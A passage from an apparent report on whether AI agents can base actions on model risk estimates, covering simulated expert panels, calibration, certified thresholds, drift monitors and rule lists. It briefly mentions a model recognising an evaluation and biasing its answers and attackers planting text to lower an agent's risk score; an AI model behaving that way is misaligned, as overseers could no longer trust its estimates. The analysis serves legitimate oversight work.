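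Zheng and Zhang call this "Cooke weighting", but it keeps only the principle of weighting by seed performance. It has no percentiles, bins or separate information score. It also has no cut-off, so even a very poor model keeps some weight, whereas the classical model would have given the overconfident engineer none. The log score also combines knowledge and calibration in one figure. A model that always put 10% on each of ten choices would be calibrated but still score badly, and its score alone would not show whether the cause was ignorance or overconfidence.

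The table gives results for the seven-model panel on MMLU-Pro. A confident error is a wrong answer with a probability above 70%.

| Method | Correct answers (%) | Confident errors (%) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model (Claude) | 87.97 | 3.29 | 0.231 |
| Majority vote | 84.22 | 4.97 | 0.259 |
| Equal weights | 83.81 | 1.76 | 0.277 |
| One seed-based weight per model | 86.99 | 1.79 | 0.246 |
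| Separate weights for each subject | 87.78 | 1.82 | 0.231 |

Weighting by subject was four points more accurate than equal weights, but it did no better than Claude alone on accuracy or the Brier score. Both weightings produced fewer confident errors than Claude, since averaging several models pulls extreme probabilities towards the middle. An operator who already knows which model is best therefore gains little from the panel on questions like these.

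Seed questions were more useful for finding a model's weak subjects. Zheng and Zhang combined three real models with five artificial ones that were generally reliable but confidently wrong about economics. On economics questions, equal weights gave 67% correct answers, one weight per model gave 85%, and separate weights for each subject gave 89%. On the original seven-model panel, however, subject weights were less accurate than a single weight per model with five seeds per subject (85.9% against 86.5%) and more accurate with fifty (87.4% against 86.8%). A company with few recorded incidents of each kind would probably do better to judge its models on all of them together.

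### Scalable Delphi

Lorenz and Fritz wanted estimates of quantities that, unlike the answers to exam questions, nobody can look up, such as the chance that a ransomware attack on a regional hospital succeeds. Their method, Scalable Delphi, keeps Delphi's rounds but replaces the human experts with one language model that answers as five experts, each with a written persona. The security panel has a defensive specialist, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a threat intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Each gives an estimate, a plausible range and reasons. A language model also acts as mediator and summarises the answers without saying who gave them, and the five personas then revise their answers.

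Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panels on questions with known answers. They used three public benchmarks that measure how often AI agents succeed at security tasks: Cybench, with 40 hacking puzzles; BountyBench, with 40 real flaws for which companies had offered rewards; and CyberGym, with 1,507 flaws in open-source software. They hid one success rate at a time, showed the panel the remaining results with descriptions of the agents, and asked it to estimate the missing rate. They used a single round and averaged the five answers.

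With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, both since overtaken by stronger models, estimated success rates had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98 with true success rates, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the remaining agents. Two open-weight models, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, did about as well as the commercial ones. Llama-4 Maverick, the only model tested without extended reasoning, did worse on Cybench, with a correlation of 0.74 and an average error of 10.8 points.

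Lorenz and Fritz removed evidence to see what the estimates depended on. When they hid the names and descriptions of both agents and benchmarks and left only the numbers, the correlations fell to −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym. Guesses near the average of the visible scores tend to produce a negative correlation, because hiding a high score lowers that average. Restoring all the names and descriptions raised the correlations to 0.97 and 0.92, and raised the BountyBench correlation, measured within each type of task, from 0.30 to 0.71. Most of the improvement came from the agents' names, and describing the benchmark alone hardly helped. The panels' skill on this test was therefore largely in knowing which AI models are strong and placing them among the visible scores.

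The models' estimates were not just published scores recalled from memory. When Lorenz and Fritz asked the two commercial models to give the Cybench results from memory, the average errors were 18.9 points for GPT-5.1 and 13.4 for Opus 4.1, about three to four times as large as with the full evidence. BountyBench and CyberGym also appeared after both models' training data ended.

The ranges were less reliable than the estimates. They contained the true success rate in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark, and Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading them as calibrated confidence intervals. If an analyst treated them as 5th and 95th percentiles, their accuracy would vary from about that of the careful engineer, whose ranges contained eight of ten true values, to about that of the overconfident engineer, whose ranges contained four. An agent that needs the average cost of a failure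 relies on the upper end of such a range, as the $12,000 median example showed.

### Three expert studies repeated with models

Lorenz and Fritz next repeated three studies of human experts, this time with two rounds. The questions in these studies have no known answers, so they compared their results with the experts' estimates.

The first study asked two groups of cybersecurity specialists how likely an attacker would be to develop working malware with help from AI at each of five levels of ability. The chance without AI was 25%. On average, GPT-5.1's panel differed from one human group by 5.0 percentage points, and Opus 4.1's by 12.8. The two human groups differed from each other by 16.6 points, so closeness to a human panel is a loose standard.

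The second study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), concerned ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. Nine experts estimated ten quantities, again for AI of increasing ability. The model panels' estimates were close to the human medians for probabilities but not for counts. These are the second-round medians for the most capable AI in the study.

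| Quantity | Value without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

Multiplying the two rows gives roughly 12,000 attempts a year from the human figures, 8,400 from GPT-5.1's and 157,500 from Opus 4.1's. The written reasons don't explain the gap. Both models' reasons included limits such as law enforcement and a saturated market, but the models estimated the effect of those limits very differently.

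For the ransom payment, the reasons did help. According to the worksheet, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay $550,000 on average. The human experts estimated the amount per paying victim. In each model panel, four of the five personas instead started from $165,000, which is 30% of $550,000, the average over all victims. A risk model that applied the 30% payment rate to that figure would count the non-payers twice and understate the loss by a factor of more than three. The worksheet was ambiguous. Once Lorenz and Fritz specified that the amount was conditional on payment, every persona's estimate for the least capable AI fell within 6% of $550,000.

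The second Delphi round made this mistake worse. The one Opus 4.1 persona that read the question as intended first answered $575,000, then cut its figure to $275,000 after the mediator's summary showed it was an outlier. The corresponding GPT-5.1 persona kept its answer and correctly suggested that the others had included the chance of payment in their figures. Agreement after discussion is weak evidence of accuracy when most of the panel has made the same error.

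In the third study, published in 2019, Jonathan Bamber and colleagues used Cooke's method to question 22 specialists about how much melting ice sheets would raise the sea. For 2050 with high warming, the human median was 120 millimetres and both model medians were about 65. For 2300, GPT-5.1's median was still about half the human figure and Opus 4.1's was close to it, so the two models differed by a factor of 2.6. Lorenz and Fritz also reran the GPT-5.1 panel with measurements from after 2018, which lowered its medians by 11% to 28%. A human panel would have had to reconvene to make the same update. A two-round run of the ransomware study took about eleven minutes with either model and cost $11 with GPT-5.1 or $76 with Opus 4.1, whereas the human version took eight weeks and cost about $10,000.

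Extra personas are cheap to run but add little independent judgement, so five personas of one model that agree about the migration are closer to one expert answering five times than to five experts. In the ransomware study, different personas of one model gave first-round answers 2.4 percentage points apart, while the same persona on two different models gave answers 4.8 points apart. After the mediator's summary, the gap between personas fell to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty from the first-round spread and from disagreement between models.

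### Simulated experts in cyber risk models

The ransomware panel was part of a larger project in which Murray and colleagues built models of nine kinds of AI-assisted cyberattack. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, their yearly attempts, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. It also splits the probability into steps, such as getting into a network and then moving through it. The nine models covered several levels of AI ability and needed thousands of estimates. The human experts supplied estimates for one scenario. For the full set, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, again with five personas but with only one round.

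In the ransomware scenario, which both human and simulated experts estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. The simulated experts' estimates of attackers, attempts and damage were up to 70% lower. When the estimates are multiplied together, the increase in total risk could be more than ten times larger for the human experts than for the simulated ones. Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth, but a rule that compares expected harm with a fixed threshold could easily lead to opposite decisions depending on whose estimates it used.

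Some of the simulated estimates were also inconsistent with each other. Under the prompt's assumptions, an AI able to solve a hard task could also solve all the easier ones, so the estimated risk should never have fallen as the tasks got harder, but it sometimes did. In two scenarios, the estimated risk was lower with the best AI of late 2025 than with no AI. The simulated experts argued that current tools might hinder an attacker. They also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the no-AI baseline, which cut off the long upper tail and lowered the average. Murray and colleagues present the totals as illustrations and advise against basing decisions on them for now.

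The companion paper *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team checked its simulated experts. Their estimates generally rose with task difficulty and responded sensibly to stronger attackers and better defences. When the researchers based the estimates on two different benchmarks of similar skills, the results differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points. These checks can expose an incoherent estimator, but an estimator could pass them all and still be wrong by a factor of ten. The team gave a human reviewer a harder test by falsifying three of twelve probabilities, along with the supporting reasons, and the reviewer objected to all three. An operator could use the same test on a model that reviews an agent's risk estimates.

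Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) describe the state of the field in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drawing on a workshop with 22 specialists. They write that agreement between simulated and human experts looked promising, but that nobody had yet shown the simulated estimates to be accurate in absolute terms. They also consider it circular to have language models estimate the dangers of language models, since a more capable model might recognise the exercise and bias its answers. The same concern applies to an agent whose underlying model rates the risk of its next command.

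### Small questions or one large one

Critics of the cyber risk models also object to the questions. They would show experts everything known about a new AI system and ask directly how much damage it is likely to cause in a year. An expert answering that question can allow for attackers flocking to a profitable method, or for defenders spending more once losses mount. Multiplying separate estimates together leaves out such effects unless someone has built them in. Jackson and colleagues note that most current models treat their quantities as independent, and that with ten quantities, somebody would have to estimate the dependence within each of 45 pairs.

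Small errors also compound. If an estimator puts each of ten factors 10% too low, the product is 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 times the true value, or 65% too low. Errors in different directions partly cancel, but the simulated experts' low counts suggest that their errors may not.

Murray and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They write that an analyst who splits a question has to list the routes to an outcome, and will miss some that an expert would have allowed for without thinking about them. Different experts may also picture different mechanisms behind the same small question, so that their combined answers describe no attack that could happen. However, the team points out that small questions are easier to answer and show which step adds most to the risk, and that experts who disagree about a single total may also be imagining different scenarios without noticing. Experiments on human judgement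 from the 1980s and 1990s found that breaking a question up improved estimates, but none involved language models or AI-assisted attacks, and the team had not compared split questions with single ones on its own scenarios.

For the migration, an operator could make that comparison easily. The model could estimate the total cost of each past incident directly, then estimate the hours of downtime, the cost per hour and the price of restoring lost records, and combine these into a second estimate of the total. The operator could then score both sets of percentiles against the company's records to see which form of question to use for the next migration.

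## The case for setting the threshold from recorded outcomes

A company that keeps records of past cases can look up how often harm followed at each score and set the threshold where harm was rare enough. This is simpler than grading a model's estimates. The score only has to rank harmful cases above harmless ones, so it can work even if it isn't a true probability. In the ten-migration example, model A's estimates were badly wrong, but a threshold of 0.8 separated all the failures from the successes.

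The same pattern appears in real data from the attack detector Qwen3Guard. Of the prompts it scored below 0.15, 47.8% were attacks. Messoudi and Mansar instead used 1,051 labelled prompts to choose a threshold meant to keep attacks to at most 15% of the prompts that passed. With that threshold, attacks made up 13.5% of the prompts that passed, and 93.1% of the harmless prompts still got through.

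### Turning scores into frequencies

One way to use the records is to correct the model's scores and then treat them as probabilities again. Suppose a company has records of 300 past commands from an agent, each with a model's estimated probability of harm and a note of whether harm followed. The company could use these records to fit a correction by temperature scaling, Platt scaling or isotonic regression, all standard methods.

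Temperature scaling changes how extreme the probabilities are. If sₖ is the log-probability of option k, the corrected probability is exp(sₖ / T) divided by the sum of the same expression over all the options. For a yes/no question, this divides the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), by T, so a T above 1 pulls every estimate towards 0.5. Platt scaling has two adjustable numbers, a and b, and sets the new log-odds to a × (old log-odds) + b. Isotonic regression assigns each score the observed frequency of harm instead of applying a formula, and merges neighbouring groups wherever the frequency would otherwise fall as the score rises.

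Here are the best fits for the 300 commands.

| Raw score | Commands | Harmful | Temperature (T ≈ 2.4) | Platt (a ≈ 1, b ≈ −2.2) | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100 | 3 | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 31 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Temperature scaling fails here because a score of 0.5 stays at 0.5 for any T. It suits a model whose scores are too extreme in both directions, but it can't correct one that consistently overestimates rare events, as Jev did with rare emotion labels. If the first two groups had contained 12 and 8 harmful commands, isotonic regression would have merged them and given both a probability of 0.10.

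Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026) applied Platt scaling to NEXUS, a safety monitor that checks an agent's plan before any tool runs. NEXUS uses nine fixed rules, a scan for items such as passwords, and a risk score. The score comes from a logistic regression on nine features of the plan, including its length, its cost and whether any step is irreversible, so it is not a language model's estimate. They fitted the scaling on 60 synthetic plans and tested it on 128 others, where it cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.085 to 0.013. Isotonic regression brought the error to 0.012, but they preferred Platt scaling because isotonic regression can overfit a sample as small as 60.

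The test was small, and sorting 128 plans into 15 bands leaves some bands nearly empty. Changing the threshold on the corrected score also made almost no difference to safety. NEXUS caught about 94% of unsafe plans at every threshold, because the rules caught them. The score helped to choose between blocking a plan and asking the user to confirm it. Compared with the rules alone, it moved 35 plans from confirmation to blocking, all correctly.

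Some scores, like model B's, contain no information that recalibration can use. AgentHarm is a benchmark in which harmful and harmless requests often call for the same tools. Half of its 352 cases are harmful, as were 50.8% of those NEXUS flagged. The features NEXUS examines are nearly the same for both kinds of request, so more outcome data would not separate the two.

### Learn Then Test

A recalibrated probability is an estimate, and a threshold based on it can still let through too much harm. In *Learn then Test*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) proposed testing the threshold against recorded outcomes. Their method works with any model, even one with badly calibrated scores. Messoudi and Mansar adapted it to decisions where a system must either allow a case or take a cautious fallback action, such as blocking it. They control the false omission rate, which is the share of allowed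 cases that were harmful.

The procedure has five steps.

1. The operator sets a risk budget α, the highest acceptable false omission rate, and an error level δ, the acceptable chance of certifying a threshold that breaks the budget.
2. Using separate data, the operator lists candidate thresholds and fixes the order in which to test them, usually from strict to permissive.
3. For each candidate, the operator counts the labelled cases that score below it (N) and the harmful ones among them (K).
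4. The operator calculates a p-value, the probability of seeing K or fewer harmful cases among N if the true rate were exactly α:

   p = Σ C(N, k) αᵏ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 0 to K, where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases from N.

5. If p is at most δ, the candidate passes and the operator tests the next one. Testing stops at the first failure, and the system uses the most permissive threshold that passed. If none passed, every case gets the fallback action.

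Suppose α is 5%, δ is 10%, and the labelled cases give these results.

| Threshold | Allowed (N) | Harmful (K) | Observed rate | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60 | 0 | 0% | 0.046 | passes |
| 0.2 | 120 | 2 | 1.7% | 0.057 | passes |
| 0.3 | 200 | 8 | 4.0% | 0.327 | fails |

The system would use a threshold of 0.2. The observed rate at 0.3 was also under 5%, but a threshold with a true rate of 5% would produce an observed rate that low or lower about a third of the time.

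The fixed order matters because an operator who tested 200 thresholds separately, each with a 10% chance of a false pass, would probably certify some bad ones by luck. A common remedy is to divide δ by the number of tests, which here would require a p-value below 0.0005. Fixed-order testing doesn't need this stricter cutoff, because the procedure can't certify any bad threshold without first passing the earliest bad one in the sequence, and the chance of that is at most δ.

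The order can also disadvantage the operator, because a strict threshold that allows only a few cases may fail for lack of data and end the sequence. Messoudi and Mansar therefore skipped candidate thresholds that had too few cases to pass the test.

The guarantee means that if many companies followed the procedure, each with its own fresh sample of labelled cases, at most about one in ten would end up with a threshold whose true rate exceeded the budget. A related method, conformal risk control, keeps the risk within budget only on average over such samples. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) compares the two methods and notes that the stronger guarantee requires a stricter threshold and typically more labelled cases.

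### A test on six datasets

Messoudi and Mansar tried the procedure on six English-language datasets. WildGuardMix and Aegis contain harmful and harmless prompts, S-Labs contains prompt injections, and ATBench contains records of agents behaving safely or unsafely. SciDocs and StackOverflow test whether a system can discard irrelevant documents, so a "harmful" error means discarding a relevant one. For each dataset, they used between 250 and 1,051 labelled cases to choose thresholds and about as many to test them.

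Four of the scorers were commercial typed decision models: Jev, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna endpoint, Span-01 and Solar-Decide. Another was Kev, a small open model, which the researchers tested both as released and after fine-tuning. They compared these with Qwen3Guard on three datasets, a commercial document-ranking model on the two document sets, and a simple logistic regression fitted separately to each dataset. This gave 47 pairs of scorer and dataset, each tested at six risk budgets from 5% to 50%, for a total of 282 settings.

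They compared three ways of choosing the threshold. The naive rule sets the threshold equal to the budget, as in the Qwen3Guard example. The empirical rule takes the most useful threshold whose observed rate on the labelled cases is within budget. The third is Learn Then Test, with δ at 10%. This table covers only the settings in which the rule returned a threshold and allowed at least one test case, because otherwise there was no risk to measure.

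| Rule | Settings with a measured risk | Over budget | Average excess (points) | Largest excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 250 | 105 (42.0%) | 7.09 | 73.26 |
| Empirical | 209 | 108 (51.7%) | 1.17 | 8.57 |
| Learn Then Test | 153 | 12 (7.8%) | 0.10 | 3.47 |

The two simpler rules failed about equally often, but the naive rule's failures were much larger. The empirical rule picks a threshold that only just meets the budget on one sample, so it narrowly exceeded the budget on about half of the new samples. When scores are miscalibrated, nothing limits how far the naive rule can exceed the budget. On Aegis, 60.9% of the prompts it allowed using Span-01's scores were harmful, against a budget of 15%.

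The 7.8% somewhat overstates Learn Then Test's reliability because it excludes the 129 of 282 settings where the method returned no threshold, including many where the data were scarce or the scorer was weak. Across all 282 settings, its failure rate was 4% and the naive rule's was 37%, but a system that blocks everything would score 0% on that measure. Learn Then Test returned thresholds less often when the budget was strict. At 5%, it certified one for only 10 of the 47 pairs, compared with 24 at 15% and 36 at 50%.

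Jev's results at a 15% budget depend heavily on the task. "Useful" is the percentage of harmless prompts or agent records the system allowed, or of irrelevant documents it discarded.

| Dataset | Jev's ECE | Naive: risk (%) | Naive: useful (%) | Learn Then Test: risk (%) | Learn Then Test: useful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | 0.034 | 3.3 | 68.7 | 12.8 | 96.8 |
| Aegis | 0.183 | 20.8 | 83.8 | 11.7 | 67.0 |
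| S-Labs | 0.185 | 11.2 | 86.1 | 10.2 | 79.0 |
| ATBench | 0.076 | 33.3 | 3.1 | none certified | none certified |
| SciDocs | 0.290 | 22.8 | 90.9 | 13.7 | 76.8 |
| StackOverflow | 0.099 | 8.1 | 25.1 | 16.6 | 44.3 |

On Aegis and SciDocs, staying within budget reduced useful action by 14 to 17 points. On WildGuardMix, the labelled cases showed that the naive threshold was stricter than necessary, and the system could safely allow 28 points more of the harmless prompts. The ECE did not predict these results well. ATBench had Jev's second-lowest ECE but was the only dataset where no threshold passed, because Jev's ranking of cases was least accurate there (an AUROC of 0.768).

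Labelled outcomes can also improve the scorer. The researchers fine-tuned Kev on about 10,000 labelled examples for 37 minutes, using a single consumer graphics card. At the 15% budget, the released version had a certified threshold on only one of the six datasets, while the fine-tuned version had one on all six.

### How many labelled cases it takes

These budgets are far looser than most agents would need, and tighter ones require much more data. The smallest sufficient sample is one with no harmful cases at all. If a threshold allows n labelled cases and none was harmful, only the first term of the p-value's sum remains, and the threshold passes if

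(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ.

Taking logarithms gives the sample-size formula from the migration example, n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α). The inequality changes direction because we divide by log(1 − α), which is negative. With δ = 0.1, a budget of 1% requires 230 allowed cases, and a budget of 1 in 10,000 requires 23,025. For small budgets n is close to 2.3 / α, so a budget ten times tighter requires about ten times as many cases. If one of the cases is harmful, the two requirements rise to 388 and 38,896.

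A better model makes a clean sample more likely, but it doesn't reduce these numbers, which depend only on α and δ. The operator must also label more cases than the formula gives, because only cases below the threshold count toward the total. If the threshold allows a quarter of all commands, the operator must label about 92,100 commands for a budget of 1 in 10,000. At ten migrations a week, a company would need almost nine years to collect the 4,605 clean cases that its migration threshold requires.

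Collecting labels from a running system is also difficult because blocked commands have no outcomes. To test a more permissive threshold, the company must let some of those commands run or pay someone to judge what the commands would have done.

### When new cases differ from the old ones

The main objection is that the guarantee assumes future cases come from the same source as the labelled ones. Messoudi and Mansar list this as the first limitation of their study. The assumption can fail because companies change their software, users bring new requests, and attackers look for whatever the threshold lets through.

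A threshold can exceed the risk budget just because attacks become more common. Suppose it lets through 90% of harmless prompts and 10% of attacks. If 1% of all prompts are attacks, about 0.1% of the allowed prompts are attacks. If 10% of all prompts are attacks, that figure rises to about 1.2%, even though the model ranks prompts as well as before.

In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of larger changes. They gave two open Qwen3 models a Jev-style interface, certified thresholds with Learn Then Test at a 10% budget, and tested the thresholds on nine altered or unfamiliar datasets. With three training runs per model, this gave 27 tests of each. If the new data had matched the old, the guarantee would have allowed for about three failures. When the score was the probability of the model's top answer, the smaller model exceeded the budget in 15 tests and the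 larger in 5. A score that also accounted for the runner-up's probability and the number of options cut this to 5 and 3. The guarantee no longer applied with either score, but the second, whose meaning changed less from task to task, led to fewer failures.

Tool-using agents have the same problem. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) found that a frozen threshold for language models' tool calls exceeded its budget more often the more the new calls differed from the old ones. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) reports that after an agent's tools and retrieved documents changed, thresholds based only on prompts or final answers became too permissive. Thresholds based on the agent's whole sequence of steps worked better, though the safest settings required more interventions.

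Supporters of risk control reply that operators should watch for such changes and refit the threshold when they occur. This is difficult because true labels arrive slowly. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that uses a second model to label most new cases, and a few true labels to estimate and remove that model's bias. The monitor raises an alarm when a lower bound on the average risk since deployment exceeds an upper bound on the original risk by more than a set tolerance. The operator can fix the probability of a false alarm in advance, whatever the quality of the second model. The method does not guarantee how soon it will detect a real increase in risk, and because it averages over the whole period since deployment, a long good record can hide a recent deterioration.

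Monitoring without true labels takes less work but can miss entire kinds of change. In Saeed and colleagues' simulations, detectors based on how unfamiliar the inputs looked caught 97% to 98% of complete changes of subject. They caught almost none of the changes in how common each answer was, because each input still looked normal. A test that counted the model's answers caught 95% to 99% of those changes, after about 36 cases.

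Refitting to new data requires new labels. Saeed and colleagues retrained their models on each new kind of data and certified a new threshold on 160 cases. This worked well on one dataset, where the larger model answered 67% of questions with an error rate of 3.5%. On another, the models answered almost no questions, and 27% to 40% of their few answers were wrong. The smaller model also slightly exceeded the 10% error budget on its original data. The researchers called certification on so few cases fragile.

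In *Conformal Selective Acting*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) propose certifying thresholds continuously instead. Their method keeps a running total for each candidate threshold, starting at 1. Each time the threshold would have allowed a case, the method multiplies the total by 1 + λα if the case was good and by 1 − λ(1 − α) if it was bad, where λ is a small stake chosen before the outcome is known. If the threshold is unsafe, the chance that its total ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. A threshold becomes available once its total passes a similar limit, set higher to account for testing several candidates together.

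The paper compared the methods on 16 sets of test questions, deliberately reordered to be as misleading as possible. Learn Then Test exceeded the error limit on four sets, with a worst error rate of 31.8%, and never acted on ten. The paper's own method stayed within the limit on every set but never acted on nine. It also needs an automatic check that can reliably mark each answer right or wrong immediately. A hospital can run such a check on a drug dose, but no company can check that quickly whether someone will need a record its agent has just deleted. If a harm has never occurred, the operator also has no outcomes to refit from.

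## The case for keeping estimates out of the decision

A company can control an agent without estimating any risks. Someone lists the actions the agent may take, may never take, and may take only with an engineer's approval, and ordinary code outside the model enforces the list. The agent might be allowed to add a column to a database but need approval to delete a table. The list doesn't depend on a record of past harms, so it can cover a harm that has never happened.

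An engineer can also check the list before the agent does anything, by running it on last year's migration scripts to see which ones it holds back and whether any dangerous ones get through. The same script gets the same answer every time, which is not true of a model's estimate. Kim and Kang greatly changed the probabilities that models gave to the same answers just by altering the text that preceded those answers. An attacker who plants text in the agent's input might lower a risk estimate this way, but can't alter a list that the model has no power to change.

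Rules also avoid false precision. Suppose a log shows that an agent ran a migration because the estimated chance of failure was 0.0004. The figure looks like a measurement, even if there was no better basis for 0.0004 than for 0.004. When a rule sends a script to an engineer because it would delete a table, anyone can confirm this by reading the script.

Rules can also be cheap and effective. At ten migrations a week, having an engineer review every one costs $13,000 a year. Skipping all those reviews would take almost four years to save $50,000, the cost of one failure that a review would have caught. In the NEXUS safety monitor, the rules caught most of the unsafe plans and the risk score added little.

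### Probabilities with nothing behind them

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, make a more general argument against acting on estimates. They discuss the probability that AI will cause human extinction, which some people cite in calling for restrictions on AI development. They argue that a government that limits people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that a forecaster has only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic.

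One way to estimate a probability is to use a reference class, a set of similar past cases. Insurers estimate a driver's accident risk from the records of similar drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the estimate might vary by 20% depending on which records the insurer uses, and that this is accurate enough for insurance. They find no useful reference class for extinction caused by AI. Forecasters have tried the industrial revolution and the extinction of animal species, but neither shows how likely people are to build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

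A forecaster can also derive a probability from a model of how the event would happen. Scientists can estimate how often an asteroid impact would cause a global catastrophe because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency falls with size. Narayanan and Kapoor think this works only because asteroids are a purely physical system. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government.

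That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, backed by a good record on other questions. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, the median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among people with a strong forecasting record. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and a quarter said 0.25% or less.

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to explain why a good track record doesn't establish which probability estimates to trust. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event they are asked about, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One forecaster always reports the true probability, while the other reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, and so overstates the probability of a one-in-a-million event by a factor of 10,000.

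The forecasters differ only on events whose true probability is below the 1% floor, ε, and these make up a fraction ε of all events. On those events, the truthful forecaster's average advantage is of order ε under the logarithmic score and ε² under the Brier score. Averaged over all events, the advantage is about ε² and ε³, or 0.0001 and 0.000001. Chance variation in an average score over N events is about √(0.1 / N). For the advantage to exceed this variation, N has to be of order 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score, or about a hundred million forecasts, and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score, or about a trillion.

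### How much of this applies to an agent

Narayanan and Kapoor limit their claim to public policy and accept that forecasts may help companies. A company deciding whether to review its own migrations is spending its own money and doesn't need to persuade a sceptical public, although customers might reasonably ask for an explanation if it loses their records.

Routine actions also have reference classes. Companies run migrations every week and find out which ones failed, so they are much more like car insurers than people forecasting extinction. They can also detect the error in the thought experiment with far fewer cases, because they can examine rare events separately from common ones. Suppose a model gives every migration a 1% chance of failure, the lowest value an operator can expect from Jev. If 1% were right, there would be only a 5% chance of 299 migrations in a row without a failure.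 If the true rate were 0.05%, the chance would be 86%. At ten migrations a week, the company would probably have good evidence within seven months that 1% was too high.

Choosing the reference class is still a problem. If a company has run 4,000 migrations and one failed, the failure rate is 0.00025, half the action threshold of 0.0005. But if the failed migration was one of only 40 that deleted a column, the failure rate for those is 0.025, fifty times the threshold. The next migration that deletes a column belongs to both classes, and the two rates lead to opposite decisions. One failure is too little evidence to settle which rate to use.

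The argument holds almost entirely when an agent does something new, such as using a payment system for the first time, or when the possible harm is enormous. If an action could cost $50 million and a review costs $25, the agent should skip the review only if the chance of harm is below one in two million. No company could collect enough cases to check an estimate that small. A rule that always requires approval leads to the same decision a cautious person would reach by calculation, without relying on an estimate that can't be trusted.

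### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

AI developers face a similar choice when they decide whether to release a model. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) distinguish two kinds of limit that a developer can set in advance. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a developer might refuse to release a model that raised the chance of a certain amount of cybercrime damage by more than a set number of percentage points. A capability threshold is an ability, such as giving useful instructions for making a biological weapon, that requires extra safety measures once a model has it.

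Other industries use risk thresholds directly. Under US aviation guidance, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability no higher than one in a billion per flight-hour. UK nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds better in principle than capability thresholds, because they concern the harm itself and let a developer treat different dangers consistently. Fixing the limit in advance also prevents a developer from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But AI has caused few recorded incidents from which to estimate risk, and a company that wants to release a model has a reason to produce a low estimate. Testing what a model can do is much more reliable. They therefore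 recommend that developers define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. Until risk estimates become more reliable, they should "inform" these decisions but not determine them.

The same division of labour could work for an agent. The company could use its records to work out which kinds of script probably exceed its limit of one failure in 2,000 migrations, and add those to the list of scripts that require approval. People would then make and discuss the estimates in advance, and the agent would only have to follow the list.

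### What developers have done since

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has moved part of the way towards direct risk estimates. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, and added regular Risk Reports, which it says "quantify risk across all our deployed models". However, the headings in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, give the conclusions in words, calling the expected harm from known misalignment "low" and unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely". SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that the company raised one risk rating from "very low" to "low" after several cybersecurity incidents. Those words don't show whether the estimated risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

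Anthropic also kept its capability thresholds. One threshold in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The policy recommends that any developer whose model reaches this threshold make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely, but it does not set an acceptable probability.

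Regulators have moved in a similar direction. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI call for companies to report broadly the same information as Anthropic's Risk Reports. These duties to report on risk are different from a limit on the probability of harm.

Capability thresholds also need judgement. Anthropic considers its threshold for automated AI research met if it observes "or expects" AI progress to double in speed, largely because of that automation, so meeting the threshold can depend on a forecast. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging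 Indicators*, quotes a November filing in which Anthropic said it had met the main threshold because of what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed in current ones.

Capability thresholds do not remove the incentive to bias the result either. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic rewrote its policy partly because reaching a threshold could trigger very burdensome measures or even a pause, which gave the company a reason not to declare that it had reached one.

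### Where rules fail

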